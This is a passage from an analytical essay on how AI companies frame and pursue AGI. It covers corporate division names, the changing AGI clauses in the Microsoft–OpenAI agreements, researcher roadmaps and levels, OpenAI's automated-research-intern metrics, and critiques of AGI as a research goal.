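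The disagreement is partly about where to begin. Frontier labs start with a broad model and add what it lacks, while Silver and LeCun fear that this starting point will limit what can be built on it. Silver's concern is the stronger one, since a system that inherits human concepts may never search for better ones. Yet the Riemann proof shows that a model trained on human mathematics can help to go well beyond it, at least when a computer can check the steps.

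Continual learning is a fairer test of the two approaches, because both sides agree that it matters. An assistant that works in one office for 2,000 hours a year and takes in 10,000 tokens an hour would see 20 million tokens in a year. That is many times what most current models can consider at once, so the assistant would have to summarise, guessing which details it will need later. If models with good notes keep improving throughout the year, the labs will have achieved continual learning with a modest addition to their existing systems. If those models level off after a few months while an agent that changes its own network keeps improving, Sutton and Silver will have been right about the more direct route. Neither Ineffable nor SSI has yet shown an agent that could be tested this way.

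## How names, contracts and roadmaps change the answer

Few outsiders can test what a company's agents learn over a year, so most judge a research programme by what it publishes about itself, such as its division names, contracts and goals. These are useful evidence, but companies also use them to recruit researchers, attract investors and bargain with partners.

### Divisions named after AGI and superintelligence

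*Who's Involved?*, by the physicist Aguirre, lists eight companies that, as of early 2025, intended to develop AGI according to their public statements or survey answers. They include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and three Chinese companies. One of the Chinese companies, Zhipu, described its work on a video generator like OpenAI's Sora as a pathway to AGI, whereas OpenAI has since moved Sora off its main line of research. Amazon is not on the list, although it has had an AGI organisation since 2023.

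That organisation grew out of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Chief executive Andy Jassy put Alexa's head scientist, Rohit Prasad, in charge of a central team, named AGI, to build the company's largest language models. Its main products are the Nova models, which work with text, images and video. Amazon sells them through its cloud business. A smaller AGI laboratory in San Francisco built Nova Act, an agent that operates a web browser. David Luan, the laboratory's first head, defined AGI as a system that can help people do anything they do on a computer. This is a much lower standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, because a system can help people without outperforming them.

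Anthropic and Google's Gemini team do much the same work as Amazon's AGI group, but without "AGI" in their names. The term is more informative inside Amazon, where it distinguishes the group from the many other scientists who use clearly narrow systems to forecast demand, plan deliveries and rank products.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised in 2024 to "build general intelligence", and in June 2025 he renamed the company's AI organisation Meta Superintelligence Labs. That August, Meta divided it into four groups. TBD Lab would train the largest models, FAIR would continue Meta's long-standing research, and the other two would handle products and infrastructure. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the organisation, including some at FAIR but none at TBD Lab. Yann LeCun had been developing world models at FAIR, and he considers them a more direct route to general intelligence.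 The cuts are better evidence of which method Meta favoured than the name "superintelligence", which all four groups shared.

At Microsoft, we can compare largely the same people before and after they adopted the name "superintelligence". *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. He said it would build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that the division's chief scientist and other core researchers shifted their focus to the new goal.

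The division had released a language model, MAI-1-preview, about ten weeks earlier. In June 2026 it introduced a reasoning model and models for transcription, speech, images and code. eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes Suleyman as calling them "the basic building blocks of a superintelligence". Most large AI companies offer a similar range, but few would describe a transcription model as a building block of superintelligence.

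In October 2026 the division finished pretraining a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion for any one token. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. He based the comparison on Microsoft's private tests.

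The method is the same one other frontier labs use. The keynote in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) states that the "scaling laws are holding" and predicts a further thousandfold increase in the computing power behind frontier models within a few years.

Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, describes its work in more ordinary terms in GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). His priority is to build good models, both general and specialised, because a specialised model can often do a company's work equally well at a fraction of the cost. His team is building one with the Mayo Clinic from the hospital group's clinical data. Asked about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means." The title of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) applies the word "superintelligence" to a single field, but a system with superhuman ability only in medicine would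 be narrow.

Microsoft AI changed its stated goal in a day but carried on with similar work at a larger scale. The more important change was legal, since a contract had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI until a few days before the announcement.

### AGI in the agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The licence would not cover AGI, so the companies needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived. Their contract became public years later as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. This definition is almost identical to the one in OpenAI's charter, and OpenAI's board was to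 decide when a system met it.

This definition works well enough as a statement of purpose, but it is a poor contract term because it has no list of jobs, no way to measure their value and no test for outperforming people. A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced these questions with a sum of money. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) quotes a report that AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder adds that the systems only had to be capable of earning this money, and that Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether they were.

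Defining AGI by profit makes it measurable, but profit has little to do with general intelligence. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising, and no one considers its advertising system an AGI.

| Agreement | How the companies would recognise AGI | What depended on it | Microsoft's own AGI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition, applied by OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI | No limit mentioned in the announcement |
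| 2023, according to press reports | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | The same | Barred until 2030, with a cap on the size of its models |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's research methods | Allowed, with limits on computing power if it uses OpenAI's technology |
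| April 2026 | No procedure | Nothing | Allowed |

The reports do not make clear which agreement introduced the bar and the cap. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also reports that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

Microsoft's stated goals in 2024 therefore did not reflect its interest in AGI. It was one of the world's largest backers of OpenAI's AGI project but could not legally have one of its own. By October 2025 it owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion according to Microsoft (2025).

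The cap applied to the amount of computation used in training, so the companies' negotiators evidently treated a very large training run as the kind of work that might lead to AGI. Microsoft could have hired a thousand people to write down common-sense facts, the Cyc project's approach, without coming near the limit. There are simpler explanations for the cap than an endorsement of the scaling hypothesis. Computing power is one of the few things an auditor can count, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in preventing its main partner from training a rival model.

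Both companies also had a financial interest in the definition of AGI. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If OpenAI's annual revenue had been $40 billion, an accepted declaration of AGI under the October 2025 terms would have saved it $8 billion a year. Microsoft stood to lose the same amount, so neither company could judge impartially whether a model was AGI. The independent panel was a sensible response to this conflict, although the companies never published the standard it was to apply.

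In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they dropped both. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep making payments until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models will run until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Decoder and Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause.

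Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" less than five months later. If the October terms had still applied, OpenAI could have put that claim to the panel, and billions of dollars would have depended on the answer. By September his remark had no effect on the payments, so it shows what he believes, but OpenAI did not have to defend it.

AGI may still matter in another contract. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, Amazon's contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion fundraising could reportedly depend on whether OpenAI lists on the stock market or achieves AGI.

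### Three roadmaps from researchers

A roadmap should be more informative than a name or a contract, because it has to set out the steps between today's systems and the goal. Whether it helps settle the dispute about scaling depends on how those steps are defined, who can check that one has been taken, and whether a larger model would automatically count as progress.

Twelve researchers from the AGI community, including Sam Adams of IBM (the lead author), Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, published *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* in 2012. They could not agree on a single route, so they described a landscape that different projects might cross in different ways. Their milestones are scenarios for a system to handle, such as learning unfamiliar video games, understanding a story, following lessons at preschool or school, and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

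Anyone with a suitable kitchen could test the last of these scenarios. Systems get no credit for their size or design, so a scaled-up language model passes or fails on the same terms as any other system. However, a team could prepare a system specially for one scenario, so the scenarios test generality only if the same system attempts several. Language models became good at school examinations while robots still struggled with tasks that a small child finds easy, an order that would have surprised most people in 2012.

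The Computing Community Consortium's 2019 roadmap for American AI research, led by Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, sets out a 20-year plan with three research themes: integrated intelligence, meaningful interaction between people and machines, and systems that understand the limits of their own learning. It also proposes national research centres, shared data and computing facilities, and more training for researchers.

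Many of these steps are things to fund, such as research centres. A government can easily check that it has opened one, but this does not show that machines have become more intelligent. The scientific goals are closer to AGI, though judging progress on them takes expert opinion. The roadmap treats combining separate abilities as a research problem in itself, so it does not favour scaling. A plan that divides intelligence into research areas can easily miss a method that ignores the divisions, and within a year GPT-3 had partly bypassed the problem of combining abilities.

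*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, measures results and leaves the method open. It compares a system with people on two scales, how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The levels of performance are:

- **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult
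- **Expert:** at least as good as the top 10%
- **Virtuoso:** at least as good as the top 1%
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone

Morris and colleagues count a system as general only if it reaches a given performance level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI and AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow.

The word "most" is imprecise. Suppose a model outperforms 95% of skilled adults at six kinds of work out of ten, but only 20% of them at the other four. It would be an expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an emerging one if it had to reach its level on every task. An evaluator could also improve the rating of a model that programs well by counting programming as three kinds of work. Morris and colleagues did not supply a set of tests, so outsiders can check a claimed level only after agreeing on the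 tasks.

Under this scheme, a larger model ranks higher only if its abilities improve. But classing ChatGPT as emerging AGI settles part of the argument in advance, because it puts every general-purpose language model on the path to AGI, while AlphaFold can never join that path by getting better at proteins. Sceptics who call language models narrow because their parameters stay fixed would reject that classification. The part of the scheme that addresses their objection is the requirement to learn new skills, which is also one of the hardest parts to test.

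In 2024 OpenAI introduced its own five-level scale: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The highest level, AI that can do the work of an organisation, has no counterpart on Google DeepMind's list (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's levels read more like a sequence of products, and it was already selling the first. OpenAI has since set goals with dates, which are easier to hold a company to.

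### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He expected the intern to run on hundreds of thousands of processors and admitted that the company might completely fail to meet these goals. Few AI companies had made such a specific public commitment.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company reached the first goal on time. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the goal as an "autonomous" intern. The adjective may have been the journalist's, but a system that works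 by itself is more impressive than one that works under direction, and OpenAI had not published a test to distinguish the two.

OpenAI supported its announcement with several kinds of evidence.

| Measure | What OpenAI found | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday by mid-August | A slower agent raises the figure |
| Spending on agents | More than $600 a day for the median researcher and $7,000 for the heaviest 10% of users | It measures use, whatever the results |
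| Experiments per researcher running them | The highest since records began in January 2025 | OpenAI's computing power also grew |
| Requests for technical help from colleagues | Fewer posts in one of the main support channels; one team stopped its help sessions | Troubleshooting is only one part of research |
| Success on tasks given to agents | Generally rose from January to July, for both easier and harder tasks | A model judged the outcomes |

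The first figure, which attracted the most attention, measures how long OpenAI's agents ran, not what they produced. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead describes it as more than three days of research output for each day that people work. A figure of 3.1 is about what one would expect if each researcher kept one agent running around the clock, since 24 hours is three eight-hour working days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more accurately treats the number as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, not of how many researchers it could replace.

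Most of these measures would also rise if OpenAI bought more processors, because researchers could run more agents for longer and start more experiments, even if the agents were no better than before. To that extent, scaling looks like progress because of how the measures are defined. OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem, warning that its overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these figures.

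The success rate is better evidence because adding agents does not automatically raise it, but OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If agents clearly succeeded at 50 of 100 tasks, clearly failed at 20 and left 30 in doubt, the published rate would be 50 out of 70, or 71%. The true rate would be 50% if all the doubtful attempts were failures. An upward trend could still be real if the share of doubtful cases stayed roughly constant.

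People were also still helping a great deal. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the definition of an intern includes tasks of "a few days", which are several times longer. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People continued to set research priorities, judge which ideas were worth pursuing, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, since interns do not normally direct a laboratory's research, but it leaves the hardest part of the job for the second goal.

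OpenAI has not said how it will decide whether it has reached that goal. Kahn describes the automated researcher as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision, but "less" is too vague to test. OpenAI could set a clear test by publishing a set of research problems and a pass mark well before March 2028, and asking an outside organisation to judge the results. METR has already done something similar at Anthropic.

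The September report also gives unusually detailed figures for spending on computing power. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons in August, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models' share rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using only about a quarter of the computing power in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed. An outsider who saw the following week's accounts would have thought Astra much less important to the company than it was, so spending is a good guide to a programme's priorities only over a longer period.

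OpenAI's short-term goal has become AI that can improve AI, and Willison (2026) suggests that recursive self-improvement is the company's "new AGI". This goal is both more specific and narrower than the old one because it concerns a single profession, AI research. Achieving it would bring OpenAI closer to general intelligence only if the automated researcher then discovered how to build it.

### Is AGI a useful goal?

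*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues from universities, companies and non-profit groups, argues that the field would do better without the term. It describes six traps that, in their view, talk of AGI makes worse. Four of them bear on whether anyone is pursuing AGI directly.

**Illusion of consensus.** People use the term AGI and assume they share a goal. But the term has been used for Luan's helper on a computer, the charter's autonomous worker and a system able to earn $100 billion, which would require quite different research.

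Vague goals make bad science easier, because researchers can explore first and decide afterwards what the results confirm. OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern is open to this criticism, because without a pass mark set in October 2025, it is hard to say which results would have counted as failure.

In a "goal lottery", researchers can adopt a goal because of luck or incentives even when the scientific case for it is weak. Deep learning benefited from existing processors that do many calculations in parallel, and companies that already own such processors have an incentive to favour a theory of intelligence that requires more of them.

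Developers take on "generality debt" when they use a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions. If a company sells a hospital a model that can supposedly do anything, nobody may have decided which diagnoses it must get right or how to test them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of a system's tasks to whether its performance surprises people.

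They recommend more goals, more specific goals, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the people AI affects. They also consider whether a better definition of AGI would be enough, and cite Google DeepMind's levels as a thoughtful attempt at one. They concede that such efforts might avoid some of the traps, but think the words "intelligence" and "general" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. This is an admirable aim, but people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI.

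Other critics say AGI is mainly a marketing term. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that the promise of AGI sustains investment in data centres and distracts attention from the faults of existing products. It compares the present boom with the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which spent about a billion dollars on ambitious AI and failed to meet its own goals. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes a kind of hype that lasts because its promises lie too far in the future for anyone to check, whereas hype about a new drug, for example, ends when the trial fails.

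The divisions at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft give this view some support, since their names reveal little that would distinguish their work from that of other frontier labs. Goldman and Kahn write that superintelligence is, for now, "better marketing than science". But a term can attract investors and still describe what a company is trying to build. OpenAI closed its first robotics team and later dropped Sora as a product to concentrate on one general-purpose model. That is a lot to give up for a slogan, though it also made commercial sense. OpenAI's goals for 2026 and 2028 also fit the theory of deep hype badly, because the dates are close enough for people to remember the goals.

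Nils Nilsson, who worked on AI at Stanford for decades, made a good case for pursuing human-level AI in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He wanted researchers to build general systems that people could teach to do many jobs, instead of a separate program for each. He proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. That goal is remote, but it helps researchers choose between projects today. By Nilsson's measure, a clumsy program that can learn a second job from a short explanation counts for much more than one that handles a single company's invoices perfectly.

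AI researchers have already tried pursuing many specific goals instead of a shared distant one, when they split into specialisms such as vision and planning. The specialists did useful work, but for a long time hardly anyone was responsible for combining it. A shared distant goal gives somebody a reason to do that.

It can also protect research that has no customers yet. A business that wants a better assistant this year will pay for a model that keeps good notes, and has little reason to fund a network that learns safely for ten years. Sutton and his colleagues at Alberta were working on that problem long before companies took an interest in it, because they think general intelligence requires solving it. They also divided their plan into steps specific enough for other researchers to test, which avoids much of the vagueness that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to.
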